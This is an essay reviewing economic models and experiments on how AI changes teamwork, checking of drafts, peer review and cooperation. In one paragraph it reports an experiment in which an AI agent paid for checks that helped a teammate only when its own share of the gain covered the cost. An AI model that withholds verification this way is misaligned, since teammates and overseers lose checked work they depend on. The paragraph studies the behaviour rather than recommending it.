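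The result is different if Noor can repair Lee's half. Raising both halves by ten points is worth three hours to her, as it was when the halves counted separately. Bringing the report from 50 to 80 is therefore worth nine hours to her, and it takes 7 + *c* hours, because she has to check and improve both drafts. She will spend up to two hours checking Lee's half, up from an hour and a half. But if checking it takes three hours, and she doesn't know the subject well enough to redraft it, she has no reason to improve her own half either. Both halves then stay at 50, although they would have reached 80 if written by hand.

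For best-shot tasks, generating many drafts with AI can be very useful. Lee had no reason to contribute before AI, so AI can't reduce his effort. Noor can ask for twenty titles and use the best, which is likely to be better than the average one. This works because she can judge a title in seconds, but choosing the best of twenty experiment designs could take longer than designing one experiment.

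Most joint work probably falls between these extremes. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model treats production as a chain in which one failed step ruins the product. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor's argument that if machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable, because a failure elsewhere is less likely to waste them. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that most real jobs are like this, and gives the example of a programmer whose code only partly works.

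*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extended the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others.

Suppose, for example, that a report consists of an argument and a set of charts, that its quality is the product of the two parts' qualities, and that each hour spent on either part adds 0.1 to that part's quality. A worker with ten hours does best to spend five on each, which gives the report a quality of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine can make charts with a quality of 0.3, the worker can spend all ten hours on the argument and raise the report's quality to 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, even though the machine's charts are worse than the worker's.

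That gain depends on the worker spending the saved hours on the report, which happens in Gans and Goldfarb's model because the worker's total time is fixed. Lee would go home instead. If he used the machine's charts and spent the same five hours on the argument as before, the quality of his report would fall from 0.25 to 0.15. A manager who sees the AI tool improve Noor's reports therefore can't assume it will improve Lee's.

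Which tasks AI takes over also depends on their order. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, modelled production as a sequence of required steps, with AI able to run several neighbouring steps as a chain. A firm may do best to give AI a step that people have the advantage at, because AI is already doing the steps around it. They also found that the returns to better AI don't always rise smoothly.

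### When working less is efficient

Lower effort is often a good thing. When Noor could check Lee's half in thirty minutes, the pair produced the same report in less than half the time. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) reaches a similar result for people working alone. In its basic model, the input to a task is the worker's effort plus an amount that depends on skill and AI assistance. Workers add effort until more isn't worth it to them. If the AI is reliable, each unit of help replaces a unit of effort and output stays the same. Once the AI alone exceeds what the worker was aiming for, the worker makes no effort and more AI help raises output.

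Output can fall when AI is unreliable and people must decide how hard to work before they know whether it has failed. In Noor's original report, both colleagues add to one total. Suppose the free draft is worth 50 points four times out of five and worthless otherwise, and Noor has to set aside her time in advance. She plans to add 40 points. The report ends at 90 when the draft is good and at 40 when it isn't, which averages 80. But the points she loses in a bad report are worth more to her than the extra points in a good one. On average the report is worth 1,175 minutes to her, compared with 1,200 when she wrote it all herself.

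Noor is still much better off, because she works 400 minutes instead of 800. Lee was already doing nothing, so he saves no time, and the average value of the report to him falls from 800 minutes to 775.

Aouad and colleagues showed that whether this happens depends on how the value of an extra unit of input shrinks as the total grows. If each extra unit reduces that value by a larger percentage than the last, as it does for Noor, a more capable but unreliable AI at first lowers average output. If each reduces it by a smaller percentage, a more capable AI always raises average output.

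Making AI more reliable can also lower output. Suppose a task is worth 1 to a worker, who can always complete it by hand with effort equivalent to a loss of 0.3. AI takes no effort to use and completes the task with some known probability, but the worker can't tell whether it has succeeded. If that probability is below 70%, the worker does the task by hand and it always gets done. If the AI improves to 75%, the worker does better by relying on it, but one task in four then fails, which leaves a teammate who needs the task done worse off.

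The loss disappears if workers can judge the AI's output before deciding how much work to do. If Noor can see whether her draft is worth 50 points or nothing, she adds 30 points in the first case and 80 in the second, so the report always reaches 80. If workers can judge the output only imperfectly, some of the loss may remain.

### When working less does lasting harm

People who work less also practise less. Aouad and colleagues added this to the model by letting skill grow with effort and fade over time. More AI assistance then always shifts people towards lower skill in the long run. Output also falls if skills fade quickly without practice and the loss of skill outweighs what AI adds directly. Aouad and colleagues expect this more for advanced, recently learned skills than for basic ones, which people rarely lose. They cite a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned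 a new programming library. Those who used AI were not significantly more productive and scored 17% lower on a later test of what they had learned.

Judging AI output takes skill. In the model, a skilled worker recognises when the AI has failed and steps in, but an unskilled worker who can't tell may rely on the AI every time and so get no practice. Over many tasks, workers can split into a group that keeps its skill and a group that loses it. Noor would then do more and more of the checking, because Lee would no longer be able to do it.

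In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) study knowledge shared by a whole community. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. For example, a doctor who has noted every symptom can do little without understanding the disease. People who study their own case also add a little to the shared general knowledge, but they don't consider what others gain from it.

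AI in this model gives advice about the particular case. People respond by studying less, and at first nobody loses, because each of them cuts back only as far as the advice makes worthwhile. But they also add less to general knowledge. Those who come after them inherit less of it, which makes studying less rewarding, so they study even less. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the process with one equation:

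1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + *λE*ₜ) + *Σ*²

*X* is the precision of the community's general knowledge, *E* is everyone's combined effort, *λ* is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and *Σ*² is how much the world changes from one period to the next. If effort falls, the first term on the right grows and the community starts the next period with less precise knowledge.

The long-run effect of AI on general knowledge depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. If a 1% fall in the return to effort reduces effort by less than 4%, general knowledge settles at a lower level but doesn't vanish. If effort responds more strongly, general knowledge can collapse completely. With moderately accurate AI, this collapse happens only in communities that start with too little general knowledge, but once AI is accurate enough, it happens in every community. Whether effort responds weakly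 or strongly, under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare falls once AI accuracy passes a certain point. Below that point, more accurate AI may improve welfare.

The 4% threshold comes from the model's particular formulas, not from measurements of real behaviour. The result also depends on AI itself adding little to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some new general knowledge, the stock no longer fell to zero, though more accurate advice still lowered it. They accept that AI can make real discoveries where a machine can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. The harm might not occur if AI also made people much better at pooling what they learn.

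A team of two is much smaller than a community, but it relies on a similar by-product. When Lee wrote his half by hand, he learned how the accounts worked, and Noor could ask him about them. If neither of them has written that half for a year, a check that used to take her half an hour could take three hours, and she may no longer know enough to redraft it herself. Lee's half would then end at 50 instead of 80, even if the AI drafts were as good as they were at the start.

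## Who checks the work when writing is cheap and reading is not?

Noor checked Lee's half of their report because she wanted it to be better, but in many organisations checking is somebody's job. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz explained why in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), using the example of two men who lift heavy cargo into a truck together. The total weight they load in a day doesn't show how much each man contributed. A man who eases off gets all of the extra rest but shares the lost pay with his partner, so both ease off, and both would be better off if somebody watched them.

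The monitor can slack too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the monitor keep whatever income remains after paying the others at agreed rates, so that careful monitoring raises the monitor's own income. The monitor also needs the power to change one worker's terms, or replace that worker, without renegotiating with the whole team. In their account, holding these rights makes someone the owner of a firm.

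The arrangement suits work where a supervisor can see effort. Alchian and Demsetz contrasted dockers with a lawyer preparing a case. To direct the lawyer in detail, a supervisor would have to prepare much of the case too, so Alchian and Demsetz expected such professionals to share profits instead. Watching is even less useful for an AI-assisted report, because watching a colleague prompt a model for five minutes doesn't show whether the references support the claims.

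### Why sharing the proceeds isn't enough

Suppose two partners write reports for clients and split the fees equally. After a partner has worked *t* hours on a project, another hour of their work adds 100 − 10*t* euros to the fee. Each values an hour of free time at 40 euros. They would do best to work six hours each, because beyond that another hour adds less to the fee than their free time is worth. But each partner keeps only half of what they add. After two hours, further work adds 80 euros an hour to the fee and 40 to the partner's own income, so both stop there. Each ends up 100 euros better off than if neither had worked, compared with 180 if both had worked six hours.

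A different split doesn't help. If one partner gets 90% of the fee, she works about five and a half hours and the other doesn't work at all. Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that when nobody can observe individual effort, no rule for dividing the full proceeds gives every member the right incentive.

Border (2004) explains the reason in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on the proof, and the two partners illustrate it. If both work six hours, the fee is 840 euros. If one stops after five, the fee falls by 45 euros and that partner gains an hour worth 40. To prevent this, the partner's pay has to fall by at least 40 euros. But the fee doesn't show who stopped early, so the other partner's pay has to fall by at least 40 too. Together they must lose at least 80 euros, although there is only 45 less to share, so somebody outside the partnership has to take at least 35.

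With such an outsider, the partners could agree to receive 400 euros each if the fee reaches 840 and nothing if it doesn't. Each then gains 160 euros by working six hours, as long as the other does the same. Holmström concluded that a team may need an outsider more to keep the money when its members fall short than to watch them. But a partner who expects the other to do nothing won't work either, and the outsider is better off if the pair just misses the target. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that a team whose members dislike risk can sometimes do without an outsider. A "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone but one member after a bad result, can give them all the right incentive.

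A teacher can use Holmström's solution more easily than a firm can, because marks withheld from a weak report don't have to go to anyone else. But the teacher has to know how good the report is. Holmström assumed that everyone can see the team's total output, as the partners can see their fee. Nobody knows how good a fluent AI-assisted report is until somebody reads it carefully, and only that reader spends the time, while everyone shares the benefit. AI agents can face the same choice. In an experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol began paying for checks that helped a teammate at almost exactly the point where its share of the gain covered the cost, while Fable 5 paid in 98% of the cases where it stood to lose by paying.

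### When people check their own AI drafts

The person who prompted a draft is the first who could check it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled a worker who decides what share of tasks to hand to AI, *d*, and how much effort to spend on checking the output, *s*. Both run from 0 to 1. If the worker finds an error, he redoes the task by hand. The probability that a task succeeds is

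(1 − *d*) × *h* + *d* × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *φ* × *h*]

Here *h* is the chance that the worker gets a task right by hand, *a* is the chance that the AI gets it right, and *φ*, which rises with checking effort, is the chance that a check finds an AI error. The first part of the formula covers tasks the worker does himself. The second part covers tasks given to the AI, which end up right if the AI succeeds, or if it fails and the worker notices the error and then gets the task right by hand.

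Huang and colleagues chose default values that make the model's switches easy to see. They didn't measure them.

| Quantity | Default value |
|---|---|
| Chance of success by hand (*h*) | 75% |
| Chance of success with unchecked AI (*a*) | 65% |
| Worker's gain from success, loss from failure | 8, 6 |
| Employer's gain from success, loss from failure | 14, 12 |
| Worker's effort on a task by hand | 5(1 − *β*), where *β* is the worker's speed, from 0 to 1 |
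| Worker's effort on checking | *s* |
| Cost of running the AI | 0 |
| Chance that a check finds an error (*φ*) | 1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*), where *α* is checking ability, from 0 to 1 |
| Share of the worker's effort that the employer counts as a cost | 30% |
| Lowest payoff the employer accepts from a worker | 6.4 |

With these values, a worker who finds half of the AI's errors succeeds in 78% of tasks, compared with 75% by hand. Unchecked AI succeeds less often than the worker would by hand, but he may still prefer it. Success is worth 14 more than failure to him, so a ten-point drop in the success rate loses him 1.4. If doing the task by hand takes more effort than that, he prefers unchecked AI. Success is worth 26 more than failure to the employer, who loses 2.6 from the same drop and recovers at most 1.5 from the worker's saved effort.

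Suppose two workers would each find fewer than 24% of the AI's errors even with full effort. One needs 1.39 units of effort to do a task by hand, and the other needs 1.41. The first does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time, while the second hands everything to AI, reads none of the output, and succeeds 65% of the time. The employer's payoff is about 7.1 from the first worker but only 4.9 from the second, well below the minimum of 6.4.

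Small differences in checking ability can affect what people do just as much. Among fast workers, who need only one unit of effort for a task, one who would find 41.2% of errors with full effort does everything by hand, while one who would find 41.9% hands everything to AI and puts about three quarters of full effort into checking it. The better checker succeeds slightly less often, in 74.3% of tasks, and the employer is slightly worse off. The employer starts to gain only once a worker of this speed could find about 44% of errors.

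These switches are abrupt because every task the worker hands over brings him the same expected gain, so if handing over one is worthwhile, he should hand over all of them. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual than the other two. As his checking ability improves, a worker who already gives everything to AI starts with a light check and then checks harder. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that rises with the square of the share delegated, some workers handed over only part of their tasks, and the other switches became smoother too.

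Slow workers who check well gain the most. A worker who needs four units of effort to do the work by hand gives the employer a payoff of 6.3, just under the minimum. If he can find about 62% of errors when he checks with full effort, he hands everything to AI, checks it fairly carefully, and raises that payoff to about 7.8.

Better AI helps where workers already used it without checking, but it can lower output by leading others to rely on it. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the fast worker who is a poor checker stops working by hand when the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. His success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

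Employers who can observe checking could pay for it directly. Without a reward, a worker who needs 2.5 units of effort to do the task by hand starts checking only if he could find at least 26% of errors. A reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort lowers that threshold to 22%. Huang and colleagues found that such a reward shrinks the range of workers whose output gets worse with AI. It would work less well if workers could fake the evidence of checking, and AI can write a convincing record of a check that never happened.

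Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to data from one clinician, who read 38 chest X-rays under each of two conditions. The clinician got 17 fully right alone and 15 with AI, while the AI alone got 14 right. Using AI cut the time per case by about a third. Under the fitted model, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors and would have done better working alone. A difference of two cases could easily be due to chance, and Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a test.

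### When colleagues watch each other

Colleagues can do some of the monitoring if each sees what the previous person did. In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025) studied a team whose members work one after another. Each sees whether the person immediately before them made an effort, but the manager sees only whether the project succeeds.

Suppose effort costs each of three workers €100. The project has a 10% chance of success if nobody works, 20% if one person does, 40% if two do and 80% if all three do. The manager pays bonuses only if it succeeds. The last worker needs a bonus of €250, because shirking would lower the chance of success from 80% to 40%, and 40% of €250 is the €100 that effort costs.

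The first worker will work for a much smaller bonus. If she shirks, the second worker sees it and shirks too, because his effort is worth less to him without hers. The third then does the same, and the chance of success drops to 10%. Cheng and colleagues call this a "domino effect". Because of it, a bonus of €143 is enough for the first worker and €167 is enough for the second. The manager's expected cost is €448, compared with €600 if the workers couldn't see each other's effort.

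Now the manager replaces the middle worker with an AI that always does its part and costs €100 to run. The first worker can shirk without anyone reacting, because the third worker sees that the AI has done its work and carries on. The first worker's bonus therefore has to rise to €250, and the team costs €500, more than it did without AI. If the manager replaces the first or last worker instead, the team costs €433, because the two remaining workers can still react to each other.

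The manager can do better by replacing the first worker on half of the projects and the last worker on the other half, provided that nobody knows which projects are which. That lowers the expected cost to about €427. Cheng and colleagues proved that some randomness of this kind is always best, and that in a team of three the manager should never replace the middle worker. The last worker faces the highest risk of being replaced. Sometimes the manager should leave some AI capacity unused, so that workers can't be sure the AI is there. Workers who stay may earn more. In the example, the first worker's bonus rises to €167 and the second's to €200, while the last worker's stays at €250.

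A manager in this model would prefer an AI that can stop work when the previous person has done nothing, because that would preserve the domino effect. In a real team, this could be as simple as software that returns an incomplete section to its author instead of filling the gaps.

The model treats AI as a reliable colleague whose effort counts as much as a person's. It is more worrying if a human colleague uses AI to appear to have worked. If everyone could do that without effort, each worker would see a finished page whether or not the previous person had tried, so no one would react to shirking. In the example, all three workers would need €250, and the expected cost would return to €600. The manager would pay more because of this lost information, even if everyone kept working.

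### Whose work gets read

When there is too much to check, readers have to choose how to treat each paper. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. Authors in the model differ in reputation, meaning the probability that a paper they write is correct.

The choice works the same way for a colleague deciding what to do with someone's section. Suppose she saves an hour by using a correct section and loses two by using a wrong one. If a check takes 12 minutes, she should ignore authors who are right less than 20% of the time, because checking would take longer than the time she could expect to save. She should trust authors who are right at least 90% of the time, because checking would take longer than the time she could expect to lose to errors. She should check everyone in between. If a check takes 30 minutes, she should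 check only authors who are right between 50% and 75% of the time. If it takes 40 minutes, she should check nobody and use a section only if its author is right at least two thirds of the time.

When writing takes less effort, this range narrows even if checking a paper takes as long as before. Authors write more papers, but readers have the same total time, so spending an hour on one paper means skipping another check that may be more useful. The table shows results from Kuhle's model for one of his sets of values, in which a wrong paper does twice as much harm as a correct one does good. It starts where readers are already short of time.

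| Cost of writing | Time a check takes | Authors whose papers readers check |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Starting level | Right 35% to 82% of the time |
| Half | Unchanged | Right 51% to 74% of the time |
| One tenth | Unchanged | Right 64% to 68% of the time |
| Half | Half | Right 35% to 82% of the time |
| Half | One quarter | Everyone |

As the effort of writing a paper falls to zero, so does the share of papers that anyone checks, and readers judge entirely by reputation. They ignore unknown authors and accept established ones without criticism. But if AI reduces the time needed to check a paper proportionally faster than the effort of writing one, readers check a wider range of authors and start looking at unknown ones again. This assumes that readers still have as much time for checking as before, and don't, for instance, spend some of it writing more papers themselves.

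People relied on reputation before AI as well. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which referees judged the same paper under different names. Of the referees who saw only a Nobel laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only a junior co-author's name.

Kuhle's result applies less exactly to a small team, for two reasons. A journal can ignore a weak submission, but a team that ignores one member's section has to rewrite it. Reputation is also fixed in the model, while in practice a colleague earns it through work that others have checked. Once they stop checking, their guesses about the quality of his work stop improving. A trusted colleague who starts handing in AI drafts he hasn't read could therefore keep his good reputation for quite a while.

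AI checkers would help most if their errors differed from those of the drafts they check. Kuhle studied this using AI summaries that report the majority view of many papers. If independent authors are right 80% of the time, the summary gives the right answer as long as fewer than 37.5% of the papers repeat the answer of a single AI model. Above that share, the summary is wrong whenever the model is wrong. The limit drops to about 17% if an AI referee first rejects half of the papers that disagree with it. If the referee rejects more than three quarters of them, the summary reports the referee's answer even when AI wrote none of the papers. This gives teams a reason not to check a draft only with the model that wrote it.

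### When the checkers use AI too

People asked to check work can also hand in AI output. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models academic peer review, in which journals ask unpaid experts to report on manuscripts. In the model, an expert can decline the request, read the manuscript and write a report, or submit a report written by AI.

In the baseline example, accepting a review request takes time worth 0.08, and being seen as a good reviewer is worth 0.25. An AI report that looks 30% as good as a real one is worth 0.075 to the reviewer, which is less than 0.08, so experts who don't want to read the manuscript decline. Once AI reports look 32% as good, sending one in becomes worthwhile, and everybody accepts. The share of reviewers who read the manuscript then falls from 100% to 12.5%.

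The formulas imply that the conscientious reviewers all still read manuscripts just after the switch, but seven times as many reviewers who don't read have joined them. The journal receives more offers of help and learns less from each report. If AI reports improve further, some of the conscientious reviewers stop reading too. Before the switch, an expert reads if the effort of doing so is below 0.17, but once AI reports look 60% as good, that threshold falls to 0.10.

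Hakobyan cites Liang and colleagues (2024), who found signs of AI text in some reviews for AI conferences, and found that reviewers who used AI engaged less with authors' replies. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that these reviewers would have declined to review without AI.

Hakobyan's advice to editors reverses once reviewers switch to AI reports. Before the switch, journals should accept fewer papers, which improves selection and, in the model, also reduces the effort authors waste on outdoing each other's presentation. After it, journals should try to detect AI reports and accept more papers. Detection raises the share of reports written by reviewers who read the paper. Only those reviewers can be impressed by polish, so authors go back to polishing and are worse off. Hakobyan requires that a reform leave authors no worse off, so the editor must accept more papers to compensate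 them.

This argument for lower standards depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the editor has to compensate authors. Otherwise, the editor would have less reason to accept more papers. Hakobyan also assumes that reviewers ignore the risk of detection when deciding what to do. If they expected the journal to catch half of all AI reports, with the small penalty in the baseline example, sending one in wouldn't be worthwhile until AI reports looked 84% as good as real ones. Detection would then keep many of the unwilling reviewers away, as well as removing the AI reports that were still sent in.

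*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) focuses more on authors. It compares the time needed to check every claim with the time reviewers have. If checking them all would take twice the available time, reviewers can check only half the claims, so they judge the rest by signals that are quicker to check, such as benchmark scores or an impressive presentation. An author then divides effort between making the work correct and improving those signals.

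Suppose an author's first bit of effort on correctness returns 1 and later effort returns steadily less, down to 0, while effort on easily produced signals of quality returns 1.5 whenever nobody checks. If reviewers have time to check every claim, the author puts all their effort into correctness. If checking every claim would take twice the time reviewers have, the author puts in a quarter of their effort, and if it would take three times the time, they put in none. AI can push authors away from correctness both by multiplying claims and by making the signals even easier to produce.

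You et al. warn that a journal's reputation may hide a collapse in authors' incentives for a while, because the collapse can happen while the journal's scores still track real differences between papers. They want AI to run code, compare papers with their data and produce evidence that people can inspect. A system that only imitates human reviews would produce more scores without checking any more of the work.

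The two peer-review models give opposite predictions about how careless reviewing affects polish. In Hakobyan's model, authors polish less when reviewers stop reading, because a report from someone who hasn't read the paper is random noise. In the model of You and colleagues, authors polish more when reviewers stop checking, because reviewers in a hurry go by appearances. Which model is more accurate depends on what careless reviewers do. Someone who skims a section will probably like it better if it reads well, and so may an AI asked for an opinion on it. Careless teammates mostly skim, so the second model seems to fit teams better.

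### When standards fall, rise or give way to reputation

How a team's standards change depends largely on how much the person who accepts the work loses from an error and how long it takes them to find one.

Standards fall when the person accepting the work suffers little from its errors. Hakobyan's unwilling reviewers are in this position, and so is a colleague who approves a section that someone else will have to defend. They need a larger stake in the result, or someone who occasionally checks their reviews, because more time won't necessarily make them read more closely.

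People who care about errors but don't have time to look for them rely on the writer's reputation. A careful colleague with five AI-assisted sections to read on Sunday evening will accept the ones from people she trusts without checking them. Suppose instead that she is in a new team and guesses that her teammates are right 60% of the time. If a correct section saves her one hour and using a wrong one loses her two, she checks their work only if it takes less than 36 minutes a section. If checking takes longer, she would rather not use the work, even though more than half of it is sound.

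Standards can rise when AI makes checking much faster and the person accepting the work cares about the result. This is more likely for routine errors than for arguments, so a team may become stricter about the figures in a report while accepting its argument on trust.

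## Do people contribute less when teammates may use AI?

Noor usually can't tell whether Lee wrote his half of their report or had AI write it, and the suspicion alone might change how hard she works. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) tested a similar situation in an online experiment with 241 people from the University of Bonn's volunteer pool. People who couldn't use AI contributed less when others in their group might be using it.

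Participants played two games in groups of four, each game only once. One was the standard public goods game, with the same 20 tokens and payoffs as in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment. The other was a weakest-link task. Each player divided 20 "hours", which were really just tokens, between a private project and a shared one, and earned

20 − own hours + 1.6 × (the fewest hours any member gave).

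If all four give 20 hours, each earns 32. If one gives only 5 while the others still give 20, that player earns 23 and the other three earn 8 each. Players therefore do best to match whoever they expect to give least, and any level is an equilibrium if all four choose it. Members who expect little of each other will therefore give little, although all of them would earn more if everyone gave 20.

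Atella-Suri and Kube randomly assigned each player to one of three conditions. In the first, nobody in the group could use AI, and everyone knew that. In the second, players couldn't use AI but learned that the ban didn't cover every member, so some of the others might be using it to decide. In the third, players could use AI and knew that some of the others might too. People made the final decisions in all three conditions.

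The two economists expected players to think of AI-assisted people as more calculating. They predicted lower contributions in the public goods game, where a calculating player gives nothing, and more effort in the weakest-link game, where a calculating player can see that everyone does best at 20 hours. Players actually gave less in both games.

| Condition | People | Average tokens given | Average hours given |
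|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use AI | 81 | 9.53 | 12.62 |
| Others may use AI, but the player may not | 80 | 7.39 | 10.40 |
| The player may use AI, and others may too | 80 | 7.06 | 10.84 |

Players without AI contributed 22% less in the public goods game and 18% less in the weakest-link game when others might have it. (Atella-Suri and Kube give 29% and 21% because they divide by the lower figure.) The size of the effect is quite uncertain because individual contributions varied a lot. By a rough calculation, the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 4.4 tokens or hours. Everyone also played the public goods game first, so pessimism about the group could have carried over into the weakest-link game.

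### Why players gave less

A player who cares only about money contributes nothing in the public goods game, with or without AI in the group, so the drop in contributions there must have come from players who care about more than money.

The drop in contributions didn't come from cooperators turning into free riders. Players also filled in the kind of table that Fischbacher and colleagues used. By this measure, 73% were conditional cooperators when nobody could use AI and 80% when others might, a difference that could be due to chance. Free riders made up 12% and 13%, respectively.

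The conditional cooperators responded slightly less to others' contributions when those others might have AI. For each extra token the others gave, they added about 0.80 tokens, compared with about 0.94 when nobody had AI. The estimates imply that they gave slightly more to a group that gave almost nothing, and about two tokens less to a group that gave everything. In the weakest-link game, the tables hardly changed.

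If people respond to known contributions in much the same way whether or not AI may be involved, lower expectations of others could explain why they give less. The results of the weakest-link game fit this explanation well. Players expected the others to give 9.41 hours on average when AI might be involved, compared with 11.38 when it wasn't. After Atella-Suri and Kube accounted for these beliefs, the remaining gap in contributions was less than an hour and could easily be due to chance.

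This explanation works less well for the public goods game, where expected contributions fell only from 7.79 tokens to 7.28. What players thought the others would consider an appropriate contribution fell more, from 8.64 tokens to 6.61. But accounting for all these beliefs still leaves a gap of more than two tokens. Players also felt less close to group members who might use AI, rating their closeness at 5 on an 11-point scale instead of 6.2. Adding closeness and general attitudes to the analysis barely reduced the gap, so why players gave less remains mostly unexplained. They also answered these questions after deciding what to give, so some may have been justifying their choice.

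Players who couldn't use AI may also have given less out of resentment, because they thought it unfair that others could. But players who could use it gave about as little, so resentment is unlikely to be the only reason, unless AI advice happened to lower their contributions by a similar amount.

That advice would have depended on which chatbot a player used. Atella-Suri and Kube described the public goods game to two chatbots 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and giving everything 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT mostly recommended no hours and Gemini almost always recommended all 20. The experiment varied whether players were allowed to use AI, so it can't show how many of them asked a chatbot or followed its advice.

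An earlier experiment with a similar set-up found that giving some players a chatbot changed attitudes towards them but did not significantly change overall cooperation rates. *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas* (Shen, Karpus and colleagues, 2025) reports 484 valid responses from people who played one of two games in pairs. In the trust game, one player sends money, which the experimenters multiply, and the other decides how much to return. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by refusing to cooperate, but both do better if both cooperate. Some players had a chatbot on their screen, and their partners knew it. Players without a chatbot saw partners who had one as less warm and more competitive, and in the trust game they predicted less cooperation.

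### When one member is labelled as AI

In the Bonn experiment, AI could only advise the other people in the group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) made a program one of the members. Their 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one program. About half of the groups learned that the fourth member was an AI, and the rest believed it was a person. Each member had 100 tokens a round, and every token they contributed returned 0.375 to each member, close to the 0.4 in Bonn.

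The AI label made almost no difference. Contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, both in groups with the label and in groups without it. People in labelled groups gave 0.4 tokens less on average, and Mutzner and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. On the same scale, the gap in Bonn was nearly 11 tokens. The two estimates could be compatible, because the true gap in Bonn could be much smaller, but the experiments clearly support different conclusions.

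The label may have had little effect because players saw only the group's total after each round, so they couldn't work out who had given what. People's contributions also didn't differ significantly whether the program gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. If a member who gives all 100 tokens every round gets about the same response as one who never gives any, it isn't surprising that a label has little effect. Mutzner and colleagues think their result likely depends on individual contributions being hidden, and they expect that the label might matter if people could see what the AI did. They added the equivalence test after registering their plan, and 44 participants doubted who was really in their group, though excluding them didn't change the main finding.

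In a team like Noor and Lee's, members can often see whose part is weak and repair it. In *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams* (Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues, 2026), participants did real work in teams where each member was responsible for one segment of the task but could watch the others' segments and step in. All the teammates were programs that behaved in the same way, but some participants saw them labelled as artificial and others saw them with human-like cues.

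People did about a third less work to make up for their teammates when the teammates seemed human. The difference was similar under fixed pay and when teams competed. Getu and colleagues explain it with a model in which people get less non-monetary satisfaction from helping a teammate who seems human. One possible reason is that a person who leaves work undone may be taking advantage of the team, while a program that does so is just a bad tool. If so, Noor might happily fix a draft from her own software but resent fixing the same draft when Lee passed it on, though nobody has tested that comparison.

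### When AI joins the team as a worker

An AI that does part of the work also changes how people coordinate. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) studied this with a Nintendo game in which partners collect ingredients for a recipe. The experiment had 110 two-person teams play 12 rounds, Kogut said in *When AI Teammates Come On Board*, a 2024 interview with Harvard Business Review. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams. Playing alone, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients a round, compared with 6.4 for the average person, and only 3% of the human players beat it.

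Teams that received an AI teammate collected 8% fewer ingredients in their first round with it than teams that stayed together. The gap halved over the next four rounds and was gone by the last. Less skilled players suffered most, while the best players' teams gained slightly. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that individual people collected less once AI joined their team and bumped into other players more often.

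Lower effort may explain some of the drop. In surveys, players reported less motivation and trust, and 84% preferred their human teammates, although the AI was better at the game and good results earned the whole team a bonus. But all-human teams sharing the screen with a team that had just received an AI also did worse at first, even though they hadn't lost a member. That and the quick recovery look more like people learning to play around an unfamiliar partner than like lasting free-riding. Part of the drop may also have come from having any new partner, since the comparison teams kept their original members.

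Newer AI can take over much more of a shared task. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. Human-AI teams made 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, while teams of two people produced better images. But output per worker is a poor measure of effort, because the AI could have produced the extra advertisements while its human partner worked less.

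The table compares the experiments in which people worked or played with others who had AI or might be AI.

| Experiment | Role of the AI | What people knew about the others | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atella-Suri and Kube | May advise other members | Some of them might use AI | 22% fewer tokens and 18% fewer hours |
| Shen and colleagues | Advises the other player | The other player had an AI assistant | No significant change in cooperation |
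| Mutzner and colleagues | One member has an AI label | The label and the group's total each round | Less than 5% of the tokens each player had |
| Getu and colleagues | Teammates have an AI label or human-like cues | The label or cues, and each teammate's work | A third less repair for teammates who seemed human |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Replaces one member | All the players' moves on a shared screen | 8% lower output at first, none by the last round |

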